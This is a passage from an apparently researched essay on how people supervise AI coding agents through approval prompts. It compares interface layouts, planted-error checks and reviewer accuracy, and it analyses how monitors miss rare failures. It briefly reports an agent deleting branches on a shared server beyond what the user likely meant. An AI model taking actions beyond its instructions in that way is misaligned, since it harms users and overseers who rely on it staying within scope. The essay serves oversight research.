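Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies that go beyond the display, such as rotating supervisors and having them record their own judgment before they see the agent's. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's work to check whether supervisors catch them. They accept that better tools are necessary, but argue that no interface can make up for long shifts or a reviewer who doesn't understand the work.

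The older findings support planted errors particularly well, because a first surprise and a spell of manual control both seemed to improve later monitoring. In the SEEV model, planted errors raise expectancy. Employers can also use them to measure how often supervisors miss errors, which they can't do from a record of approvals. But supervisors may learn to spot only the kinds of error their employer plants. No one has tested whether planted errors help people catch other serious failures by agents.

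### Ten coding agents under one person

Suppose a programmer supervises ten coding agents while doing other work. Each agent asks for approval six times an hour, so a request arrives every minute. One request in 20 contains a routine error, such as editing the wrong file, which makes about three an hour. One request in 5,000 contains a serious and unexpected problem, which is about one every ten eight-hour days.

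The programmer could use one of three layouts. The older findings lead to these predictions:

| Layout | Routine errors | Serious, unexpected problems |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Agent's summary and an approve button | Most misses (partly tested) | Nearly all missed (tested only with command prompts) |
| (b) Plan and actions side by side | Fewer misses when an action departs from the plan (untested) | Little improvement when the action fits the plan (untested) |
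| (c) Evidence for each decision beside the approval control | Fewest misses (partly tested) | Fewer misses if the evidence reveals the problem, possibly more if it doesn't (untested) |

If the display shows only summaries, the programmer has to open another window to check anything. The research on information access effort suggests that a busy person will often skip this step. The summary may also repeat the agent's mistake, so reading it carefully won't always help. After 50 minutes, the programmer will have answered 50 prompts. Anthropic's testers were catching about 5% of dangerous commands after that many prompts.

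Under the proximity compatibility principle, the plan should appear beside the actions, because the programmer has to compare them. If the plan mentions two files and the agent edits a third, the mismatch should be easier to find. But if the agent has misunderstood the request, its actions can match a bad plan, and the comparison won't reveal the error. Ten pairs of panels would also leave little room for each pair or force the programmer to switch between screens.

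Showing the evidence beside the button should help more, because the programmer can compare the request with what the agent did. Hossain and colleagues came closest to testing this. They divided 80 people among four interfaces and asked each person to judge 12 requests, half of which violated the user's instructions.

| What reviewers saw | Violations approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
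|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 s |
| Details, user's instructions and a log in time order | 33% | 88% | 39 s |
| Same facts, with the relevant events linked to a statement of the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last step is the best test of layout because it changed nothing else. It reduced approved violations by an estimated 8 percentage points after adjustment, but the 95% interval runs from a 20-point reduction to a 4-point increase. For violations that depended on several linked steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 with either layout.

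The evidence came from a trusted record of the agent's actions, not from the agent's own account, so a layout that placed the agent's explanation beside the button might not work as well. Half the requests contained violations, which gave the reviewers good reason to look for them. The experiment therefore supports the prediction about expected errors but doesn't test the one about rare, unexpected errors.

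A case from Anthropic's incident log shows why the predictions for surprises differ. A user asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are separate versions of a program's code. The agent tried to delete branches on a shared server, but the user may have meant only local ones. A summary might read "removing old branches", which sounds right. A plan displayed beside the action would probably look right too, because both would mention deleting branches.

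An evidence panel could reveal the problem if it showed that the branches were on the shared server. But if its designer had expected coding errors and filled it with test results, it would show nothing wrong, and the programmer might feel safer and stop looking. Like the cues in the military search experiments, the panel could help people catch the problems its designer foresaw but make others easier to miss.

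All three layouts also show one agent at a time. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) warns that harmless quirks in individual agents might add up to a serious failure. The programmer could approve ten reasonable requests without seeing the problem they create together. The proximity compatibility principle predicts that a view of shared files and conflicting changes should help, but this is untested.

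At the median of 33 seconds per request, a programmer who receives a request every minute would spend 33 minutes of every hour reviewing linked evidence, compared with 16 minutes for short descriptions. A programmer with other work would probably start to skim and lose some of the benefit of the linked evidence. If software handled the clear cases and sent the programmer only one request in 20, reviewing the evidence would take less than two minutes an hour. A larger share of those requests would be real problems, so the programmer would have more reason to expect a problem in each one.

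The programmer would still need a way to find what the software had wrongly allowed. At the writing and reading speeds given earlier, someone reading nonstop while all ten agents were writing could read at most about 1.5% of the output. Sending the programmer a random sample of allowed actions, along with a few planted errors, would direct some of that reading to work that neither the agent nor the software had flagged. The research on expectancy suggests that this would help the programmer notice unexpected problems more than rearranging the panels would, but nobody has compared the two.
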